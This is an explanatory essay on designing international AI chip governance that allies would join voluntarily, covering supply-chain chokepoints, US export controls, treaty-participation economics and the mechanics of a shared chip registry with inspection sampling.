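# Designing international compute governance that allies would voluntarily join

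## Why AI chips can be governed, and which countries control their supply

Compute governance means using rules about AI hardware to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. The United States already practises compute governance alone by restricting which AI chips companies may sell to China. Researchers and some governments have proposed that countries practise it jointly. A chip registry would record each advanced AI chip, its owner and its location, and tracking would let an authority check that the chip is where the registry lists it. Governments would also share the work of testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for dangerous abilities.

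The United States cannot build an international system for governing AI chips on its own. Many of the companies that make the chips and chipmaking equipment are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments would have to agree to take part. What each government can contribute depends on how the hardware works and who makes it.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a vast number of multiplications and additions at once, which is nearly all the arithmetic a modern AI model needs. Analysts usually compare chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware, lists three inputs to an AI chip: a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep the die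 busy, and advanced packaging that joins them on one base.

An H100 server holds eight chips and draws about ten kilowatts. Fast networking links thousands of servers into a cluster, and one or more clusters fill a data centre. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, one of the largest, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest by power capacity is an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

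Training an AI model takes a great deal of computation. A model begins as billions or trillions of numbers with no useful pattern in them, and the developer adjusts those numbers over and over while running text and other data through the model. This work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26. Developers often don't publish these figures, so newer models may well have used more.

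An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so a single chip would need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 58,000 chips running at full speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer would probably need more than 100,000. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, which is why developers prefer to place them close together.

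Companies pay for all this because more compute has improved models fairly predictably, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown only about 50% a year since 2023. Most of the growth therefore comes from spending more on chips.

### What makes compute governable

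Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024. The nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, credit earlier work by Tim Hwang from 2018. They start from the fact that most of what goes into AI is information. Once an algorithm is published or a trained model leaks, anyone can easily copy it and run it on modest hardware that regulators are unlikely to find. Chips are physical objects, and developers need them before there is a model to leak.

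The paper names four properties that make compute suitable for governance: it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and made by very few firms. It rates compute "high" on all four, and no other input (data, algorithms or talent) "high" on any. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and can now be checked against nearly three years of evidence.

The largest AI data centers have remained easy to detect. The 2024 paper's example of a large cluster, 20,000 H100s, drew about 25 megawatts, and New Carlisle draws about forty times as much. Outsiders find such sites from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. But the catalogue behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to spot and together hold a lot of compute, and satellite images don't show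 which model is being trained inside. Sastry and colleagues also worried that developers would spread a training run over many places. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, and Google has done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Those were huge clusters belonging to well-known companies, which weren't trying to hide them. A government that wanted to hide a run would have to spread it over many small sites, which is much harder.

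Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. An algorithm has neither feature. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. The weak points for chips are smuggling and rental. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers and other sellers got more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI argues that smuggling on this scale cannot close a gap of millions of chips. That is fair for national totals, but by the arithmetic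 above, 100,000 H100s in one place would be roughly enough for a training run the size of Grok 4. A rule about shipping chips also does not by itself cover a customer who rents them by logging in from another country.

Compute is also easy to count, though the counts are approximate. Chips have serial numbers and published specifications, and a law can set a threshold in FLOP, as the European Union's AI Act does at 10^25. But Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents, which are based on a chip's peak 8-bit speed, do not fully match real performance. When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, analysts can estimate it from the model's test scores, but when Epoch AI tried this on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

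Better algorithms are a more serious problem for any fixed threshold. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that pace, a model that took 10^25 FLOP would take about an eighth as much two years later, and a developer could build its equal well below the legal line. Egan, who works at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security and was one of the nineteen authors in 2024, replies that frontier models keep needing more compute. Her best evidence is a remark by Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model many people took as proof that chips had stopped mattering. Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Both points can be true. Efficiency gains greatly weaken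 a rule meant to deny an ability permanently, but they do much less harm to a rule meant to monitor the leading developers.

The last property is concentration. A handful of firms make the chips, so a handful of governments can set conditions on them. Control over new chips matters more because the stock is growing quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, more than four-fifths of the AI compute that exists two years from now will be in chips that have not yet left the factory. Concentration can also erode, and export controls speed this up. After tighter US rules paused Nvidia's official sales to China, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, at least on paper specifications. Egan reports that the Chinese state is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a single fund.

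### The supply chain, step by step

The AI chip supply chain has several chokepoints, which are steps performed by so few firms that those firms' governments can cut off buyers. These chokepoints are in different countries.

| Step | Leading firms | Home | Other makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Huawei (China) |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States), SMIC (China) |
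| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands | None |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Smaller firms in several countries |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | Micron (United States) |
| Ownership of AI compute | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | United States | Chinese firms, with just over 5% |

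American companies dominate the design of AI chips, and this has barely changed as Nvidia has lost share to other American companies. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of processor it sells for AI. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing power at a little over 60%, with Google and Amazon holding most of the rest. Part of the difference arises because the older figure left out the chips Google designs for itself, but part is a real decline. Broadcom, the American firm that supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts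 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

Taiwan dominates fabrication, the making of the chip itself. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares cover all kinds of chips, including those in cars and washing machines, so they understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. TSMC has the vast majority of capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, the generations that matter here, and Epoch AI adds that it essentially controls advanced packaging too. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in the quarter, but it lacks the best lithography machines.

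Lithography is the step that prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a factory could make high-end chips without it, though much less efficiently. ASML depends on the German firm Zeiss for its mirrors and on its own plant in San Diego for the light source. The tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip come mainly from three American firms and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments both restrict exports of advanced chipmaking tools.

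High-bandwidth memory gets less attention than it deserves as a concentrated step in the AI chip supply chain. Sastry and colleagues gave design, lithography and fabrication as examples of such steps, and on recent data memory belongs with them. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Factories that make logic dies for phones can, within limits, make more for AI, but memory has far less spare capacity. Two of the three makers of this memory are South Korean, so South Korea has more weight in any joint scheme than the 2024 picture suggested.

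Five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so a regulator who checks only who owns a chip will often miss who is using it.

No country controls the whole AI chip supply chain. The United States comes closest, but no American firm makes advanced lithography machines, and most leading-edge factories are in East Asia, although TSMC now runs one in Arizona. The Netherlands could halt construction of new advanced factories almost anywhere, but it designs no leading AI chip and would have to buy compute from abroad.

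### How export controls work

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how leave the country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list. A seller applying for a licence tells the bureau what the goods are, how many there are, who will receive them and how they will be used. Officials may refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. US controls still apply after the goods are exported, so a company in Malaysia that buys controlled chips also needs a US licence to resell them to China.

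This leaves a gap, because factories outside the United States make most AI chips. A chip can go from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Shenzhen without passing through American territory. The United States can claim legal authority over such a chip in two ways.

One way US export rules apply to foreign-made products is through a content threshold known as de minimis. A product falls under the rules if controlled American parts, meaning parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination, make up more than a set share of its value. The share is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran. If a European firm sells a $10 million machine containing $2 million of controlled American parts, the share is 20%, so the firm can ship it to most of the world without a US licence but would need one for Iran. For certain chipmaking tools bound for China,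 the US has set the threshold at zero, so a single controlled American part can be enough.

The other is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a product was made rather than what it contains. A chip with no American parts can fall under US control if its makers used listed American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. The rule applies only to products, buyers or destinations that the bureau specifies, but its potential scope is very large, since almost every advanced chip factory uses tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, and almost every chip designer uses American software. In 2020 the bureau applied the rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. In 2022 the bureau wrote a version for advanced AI chips going to China.

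Lawyers call this kind of rule extraterritorial because it applies one country's law to conduct in another. A Taiwanese or Dutch firm obeys mostly because losing its American suppliers and customers would do too much damage to its business, even though its own government may never have agreed to the rule. Such rules work as long as American technology is hard to replace, but they give other countries and their firms a reason to develop alternatives.

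The United States made its widest use of this power in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion capped compute exports to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it within months. Egan thinks other governments had already concluded that Washington could and would ration their access, and she reports that even close allies were calling for AI compute from outside the United States.

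## What makes joining voluntary

Foreign firms have complied with American chip rules largely because they could not do without American technology, so their compliance doesn't show that their governments would sign an agreement. Economists who study treaties use the term "participation condition" for the requirement that a state expect to do at least as well inside an agreement as outside it. What the state would get by staying out is its "outside option". No court can order a sovereign state to sign, so a state for which an agreement fails this condition will either never join or eventually leave.

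A country's outside option, meaning what it gets if it refuses to join, depends on what the other countries do. If the Netherlands stays out of a chip registry and the others go ahead anyway, the Dutch still benefit from whatever safety the registry provides, but they get nothing from it if the others give up. Most of the difficulty in getting countries to join arises when the others would go ahead without them.

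### Five allies and a shared benefit

Suppose five allies are considering a registry of AI chips with inspections of large data centres. For each ally, joining means a loss of 4 units from lost sales, paperwork and disclosed secrets. Each member adds 1 unit to the security of each of the five allies, including non-members, because hostile buyers cannot quietly collect chips that a member tracks.

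If all five join, each gains 5 in security and gives up 4, for a net gain of 1. All of them prefer this to having no regime, which is worth 0. But an ally that stays out while the other four join gains 4 and gives up nothing. Joining would add only 1 to its security, so it would be 3 worse off however many others had joined. Every ally can work this out, so none joins. Economists call this free-riding, and better diplomacy would not fix it, because the allies in the example already understand their situation.

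An excludable benefit, one that members receive and non-members can be denied, would change the result. If each member receives a reward worth 3.5, an ally gets 4.5 by joining the other four and still gets 4 by staying out. Joining is better by 0.5, and it is still better if no one else has joined yet. Any reward above 3 would have the same effect.

If the members funded the reward themselves, each would contribute 3.5 to receive 3.5 and gain nothing. The reward therefore has to come from a sponsor outside the five, or be something worth more to the recipient than the provider gives up.

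Researchers have suggested several such benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes an international laboratory that would pool money and talent, and schemes to share AI technology with countries that are not at the frontier. It also describes a certification system that would penalize uncertified states by having members restrict trade in AI products with them.

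Access to AI models seems easy to offer as a reward, because giving it to one more ally takes little from the rest. An essay in Fortune (2026) describes the use of models as excludable but not strictly rivalrous. OpenAI could shut out Chinese users, but one person's use barely reduces what is left for another. Chips are harder to offer, since a chip that goes to a Dutch data centre cannot also go to a Korean one. However, anyone can download DeepSeek's openly licensed models and run them locally, so a sponsor can offer only the advantage its closed models have over the best open ones.

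### Inducements and threats

A sponsor can also get allies to join by punishing those that stay out. Suppose one of the five has a cost of 6 instead of 4, perhaps because its firms would lose more sales, and faces a penalty of 5.5 if it refuses. Joining gives it 5 in security minus the cost of 6, or −1. Refusing gives it 4 in security minus the penalty, or −1.5. It joins, and the participation condition holds, even though this ally would have had 0 if nobody had proposed the regime.

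Induced and coerced allies both satisfy the participation condition, so the condition alone cannot separate an inducement from a threat. The difference is that an induced ally ends up better off than it would have been with no regime at all, while a coerced ally is better off only than if it had been punished for staying out.

| Ally's cost of joining | What the sponsor does | Ally joins | Ally stays out | No regime |
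|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Reward of 3.5 for members | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Penalty of 3.5 for non-members | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | Penalty of 5.5 for non-members | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | Reward of 5.5 for members | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |

All these figures assume that the other four allies join. An ally with a cost of 4 that joins to avoid a penalty of 3.5 still ends up with a payoff of 1, which is better than having no regime. The penalty only stops it from free-riding on a regime it wanted anyway. So a penalty can leave every member better off, depending on what the regime costs each of them.

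The ally with a cost of 6 would join just as readily for a reward of 5.5, and would finish at 4.5. But its membership adds only 5 to the five allies' combined security. A sponsor would want to pay for that membership only if the sponsor gains too, as the United States would from Dutch cooperation on lithography.

The penalties for refusing an agreement usually come from outside it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, credits Albert Hirschman's 1945 work with the idea that a large state can turn smaller partners' dependence on its trade into political power. It also cites a recent model by Clayton and colleagues of how a dominant state coordinates threats across many economic relationships to extract concessions. An ally that refuses to track chips might therefore be penalized in a negotiation over steel. The same question of what penalties allies would face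 for refusing applies to the MATCH Act, a US bill that would press them to match American controls on chipmaking tools.

### Charging for access that allies already have

Suppose the ally with a cost of 6 already buys all the AI chips it wants, and this access is worth 5.5 to it. The United States then announces that only members of the regime may buy chips, and describes access as the reward for joining.

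Measured from the day after the announcement, when the ally has no access, joining brings it 5 in security and 5.5 in chips, and it gives up 6. The net gain of 4.5 looks like an inducement. Measured from the day before, when the ally already had the chips, it gets −1 if it joins and −1.5 if it refuses. Joining is better by 0.5 on either count, so the announcement works equally well whatever Washington calls it. But it is a threat, because an ally that joins is 1 worse off than if nobody had thought of the regime.

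In real cases, "no regime" is hard to establish because it is a claim about what would have happened, which the restricting state can dispute. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that advanced AI chips would need a licence to go to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Singapore's government replied that it was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, was seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip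 export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

The new rule did not ask Singapore to join an international regime. But suppose Washington now offered licence-free chips to any of the five countries that agreed to register and track them. Compared with the start of November, the offer would give back something Singapore already had, with new conditions attached. Washington could reply that this is the wrong comparison, because smuggling is real and would have led it to restrict these sales whether or not anyone was planning a regime. If that is true, the offer should be compared with the restriction, and it is a real improvement.

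One test is whether the restriction would make sense for a state that had no interest in getting the ally to join anything. Here it partly would. But the rule exempts many buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore often get chips without a licence when a Singaporean competitor cannot. Washington may find American firms easier to police, but Singapore could also reasonably see a commercial motive.

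The Biden administration's AI Diffusion framework had tried something similar on a much larger scale, offering better access to buyers who met security conditions. Most close allies had been buying freely, so the framework offered many of them access they already had. The Trump administration dropped it amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. This is decent evidence that governments compare a "reward" with what they already have, though chip companies were also lobbying against the framework and the new administration had little attachment to it.

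An offer is easier to defend as an inducement when it gives the ally something it never had, such as priority for scarce new chips or help building a data centre. Even then, the ally will value it less if the giver can take it away.

### How small voluntary treaties tend to be

Economists studied these problems for decades, mostly in the context of pollution, before anyone applied that work to chips. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty, so each member must find it worthwhile to stay. His first model determines the number of members, the treaty's terms and the behaviour of outsiders together. His second is a repeated game in which countries can punish a cheat, but only with punishments they would not later prefer to call off. In both models, treaties achieve little when many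 countries share the resource.

Economists call an agreement internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), early results by Barrett and by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed that typically only two or three countries join unless they get an extra incentive.

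A simple case with ten identical countries, each able to cut pollution, shows where that number comes from. Every unit cut by any country is worth 1 to each country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because a second would cost it more than it would gain. Members of a treaty also count the benefit to each other, so each of *m* members cuts *m* units, while outsiders still cut 1.

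| Members | What each member gets | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Each country gets a payoff of 9.5 with no treaty and 50 if all ten join. But a country that leaves the full treaty gets 81.5, because it avoids a cost of 50 while the other nine go on cutting almost as much as before. A member of a four-country treaty also gains by leaving, for the same reason. A treaty of two is stable, and in a treaty of three each member does equally well by staying or leaving.

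A coalition of two countries holds together because if one leaves, the other cuts its promise from 2 units to 1, and the country that left loses the benefit of the difference. The five allies considering a chip registry could not sustain even a two-member coalition, because each member's cost is 4 however many join.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus observes that countries do sustain some large agreements, such as trade pacts and military alliances, and that these are clubs. Members pay dues, and the club can exclude or penalise outsiders with little harm to itself. He proposes a climate club on the same lines. Each member would keep its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, and members would put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

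He tested the idea with a model of 15 countries and regions, using output, emissions and trade data for 2011. Each region picks whatever is best for its own economy. He tried four target prices (12.5, 25, 50 and 100 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide) with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10%, which makes 44 versions of the club. For each version, he looked for a coalition that no group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving.

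In his example for the United States, all the other high-income countries have joined, at a target of 25 dollars. Without a tariff, the United States gets 7.0 billion dollars a year in net climate benefits by staying out and loses 1.2 billion by joining, so it stays out. With a 4% tariff, it loses 8.6 billion by staying out and gains 35.5 billion by joining. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs it would collect from the countries still outside.

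With no tariff, no region joined at any target carbon price. Nordhaus also started the model from the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, with no penalty for leaving, and the coalition collapsed every time. At targets of 12.5 and 25 dollars, a tariff of 2% or more was enough to bring in every region. A target of 50 dollars needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve nearly all of the possible gains, and two regions still stayed out at 6%. At 100 dollars, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower with a target of 100 dollars than with a target of 50, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff.

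Nordhaus's tariff is a penalty, but in his model it coerces few countries in the sense used here. Across 40 versions with a tariff and 15 regions, there were 69 cases out of 600 (12%) in which a region ended up worse off than with no club. The losses fell mostly on South Africa and the region he calls Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon for what they produce. They had to make expensive emissions cuts or pay the tariff, which puts them in much the same position as the ally with a cost of 6.

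In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) agreed that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus's club requires new trade law that allows the tariffs and forbids retaliation, and he warned that it could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build.

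### Which assumptions fail for chips

The ten-country treaty assumes that countries are alike and that their contributions simply add up. But making AI chips depends on a few governments that control different inputs, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. If one of them stays out and its firms keep selling, much of the others' effort is wasted.

That can make an agreement easier to hold together. Suppose the five allies each gain 5 in security if all of them join, and nothing otherwise. Joining takes 4 from each, so an ally that leaves goes from a net gain of 1 to 0, and none needs a reward to stay. But an ally that joins while the others hold back loses 4 and gains nothing, so nobody wants to go first. The allies need confidence in each other more than they need a reward, and a rule that binds nobody until enough countries have signed can provide that confidence.

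The real situation lies between the two examples. A ban on selling the most advanced tools depends on a few suppliers, each of which matters a great deal. Tracking chips after sale also depends on the many countries where people buy, rent and resell them. Each of these countries adds a little and can hope that the others will do the work, so Barrett's pessimistic result applies better to Malaysia and Brazil than to the Netherlands.

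Nordhaus's regions differ in size and in costs, which makes his model more realistic on this point. But in his model a country gains from imposing a small tariff, so members are willing to punish outsiders, whereas a government that refuses to sell chips to an ally loses the sales, and its companies will complain. He also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, but an ally that hosts a chokepoint could hold back machines or memory, although this would hurt its own firms as well. A threat to cut off a major supplier is therefore much less believable than a threat to cut off a country that only buys.

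Every member of the climate club has the same obligation, a carbon price. Chip allies would have different obligations. One might give up sales of machines, and another might hand over customer records. Their burdens would differ, so a single reward would give some allies more than they need and fail to attract others. Tailored rewards, however, invite repeated renegotiation. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries dividing a gain of 300 by majority vote. They agree on 100 each, but two of them could then take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority could replace that split in turn. He ruled out side payments for this reason. A chip regime might have less of this problem, because the United States would offer most of the rewards and could refuse to reopen them.

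The countries in his model also care only about economic welfare. Allies have security motives too, which can push them toward joining or away from it. Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so refusing Washington may hurt them in ways that no trade model includes, even if nobody ever mentions a penalty. But a country that tells other governments where its chips are can also put its security at risk. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten the country that opens up.

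### Models of AI agreements

Formal models of AI agreements have appeared quickly in the last two years, but they are mostly about rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, or to pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mostly on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the prize for winning. If they think it bad enough, both pause out of self-interest, without needing a reward. At lower levels, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other side will cheat, and at lower levels still, they race. The paper includes only two states because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. That is reasonable for the race itself, but the two leading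 rivals do not make most of their own hardware.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing agreements, also models two major states or blocs to find which kind of treaty would give a defector the smallest advantage in the race. Treating a bloc as one player assumes that its members have already agreed with each other, which is what an alliance has to achieve.

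*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the most explicit participation condition. Two countries consider pausing frontier AI development, and each must pay to monitor the other. If either refuses, both race. A country that stays out therefore has no regime to free-ride on, unlike in the case of the five allies. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs and the race is worth 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

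At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs about 0.86, and both countries benefit. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarted would catch up with the paused frontier sooner, and the other would have less time to react. Monitoring therefore has to become more intense. After 18.9 months its cost reaches 1.5, and voluntary cooperation is no longer possible. Halving the price of monitoring extends the period of voluntary cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the first day. If the two countries also commit to matched safety research that each can verify, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts for 25.5 months.

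Gan states that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, so the dates are only illustrations. But the mechanism should also apply to allies. An ally that joins willingly may not want to stay two years later if inspections have become more expensive and the benefits have not grown.

*Bystander on the Fence* (2026) comes closer to an ally's position, although it concerns sanctions in general. One country, Home, wants help from another, Bystander, in reducing the welfare of a third, Foreign, by a set amount. If Bystander's only alternative is to stay neutral, its outside option is what it gets when every country acts on its own. If Foreign can also bid for Bystander's support, the outside option depends on Foreign's offer too. Home does not always value Bystander's help more as its aims become harsher, because tougher sanctions can leave Home better off acting alone.

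For chips, Foreign would be China, and the Bystander might be the Netherlands or South Korea. China buys chipmaking machines and memory, and it can offer to buy more. Suppose China adds 2 to what each of the five allies gets by staying out. The members-only reward then has to be worth more than 5, up from 3.

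## A shared registry of AI chips

The earlier example assumed that joining a chip registry would impose a burden of 4 units on each of the five allies, but that number was invented. The burden on a real ally depends on which chips the registry covers, who can read it, and who checks that its entries are true.

Keeping the list would be relatively easy. Registries already exist for cars, company shares and nuclear material, as a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk pointed out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year.

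### From the factory to the scrapheap

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a registry for the United States and its allies as the start of a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the first phase, members would give every state-of-the-art AI chip a unique ID and log each transfer. In the second, they would add a chain of custody and random audits. In later phases, they would put security features on the chips and deny non-members access to the chips.

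A registry needs a list of the chips it covers. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind, so the list can leave out the chips in phones and cars. Chips near the performance threshold are harder to classify. When the United States set performance limits in 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just under them. It makes sense to include borderline models from the start, because regulators can easily drop a chip from the list later but will struggle to find chips that firms have already sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the main chip-producing countries and the European Union set the threshold together, using standard speed tests. An ally has good reason to want a seat in that group, since its decisions determine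 which firms have to report.

The registry also needs an identifier for each chip. Manufacturers already mark advanced chips with serial numbers that are fairly hard to remove, but a smuggler can copy a number onto another chip. A secret key stored inside the chip is much harder to copy. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature against the registry. The registry could start with serial numbers and add keys as new models come out.

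A chip enters the registry when it leaves the factory. Belfield thinks a minimal registry could run on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC makes chips for nearly every designer, so its records would cover most new production. But Oracle and the many smaller owners, which together hold more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, would not report, and a smuggler is much more likely to buy from one of them than from Microsoft.

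Each sale needs a new entry in the registry. The buyer and seller should both confirm it, or a seller could log a sale to a company that never received anything. The buyer also has to name its real owners, because smugglers use shell companies. Under Belfield's chain of custody, the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. If a Malaysian distributor sells 500 chips to a firm that never confirms the purchase, the distributor remains responsible for them, so it has a strong reason to check its customers. Cloud companies rent out much of the world's compute, so the registry also needs entries for large rentals.

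Owners would report the chips they scrap. They could easily hide a chip by falsely reporting it as scrapped, so they would need to prove that large batches were destroyed.

Companies supply all these entries, and they can lie. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the registry with factory output logs, customs and shipping papers, and the purchase records of large data centres. Suppose a factory reports sending 50,000 chips to one country in a year. Customs officers there record 12,000 leaving again, owners report scrapping 500, and data centres declare 35,000. That leaves 2,500 chips unexplained. Some may be in a warehouse. But a smuggler who wants to close the gap has to falsely report either chips in a data centre, where an inspector can look for them, or an export, which the other country's import records will contradict. Checking exports this way works only if the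 other country is also in the registry, which is the main practical reason to share one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such a registry as a chain-of-custody layer similar to nuclear material accounting, and notes a proposal to put it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter. That would stop a government from quietly rewriting old entries, but it would not prevent or detect entries that were false from the start.

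### How many chips inspectors have to check

Suppose an ally declares 100,000 chips. Inspectors pick some at random from the registry, go to the declared locations and read the identifiers. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* chosen chips are present is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find at least one missing chip with 95% probability, the inspectors need that second number to be 5% or less, which gives

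*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Share missing | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | about 60 |
| 500 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips barely depends on the total. If 0.5% of a million declared chips are missing, 600 checks are still enough, but that is 5,000 missing chips. Detecting a loss of 500 out of a million takes about 6,000 checks, so a country with ten times the chips needs about ten times the inspection to give the same assurance about a fixed number of missing chips.

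Chips usually sit eight to a server, and a thief would probably take whole servers. Inspectors therefore need to visit 600 different servers, and reading one chip in each is enough. Reading all eight chips in each of 75 servers would also check 600 chips and might save time, but if the 500 missing chips are about 63 whole servers out of 12,500, it would find a gap only about 31% of the time.

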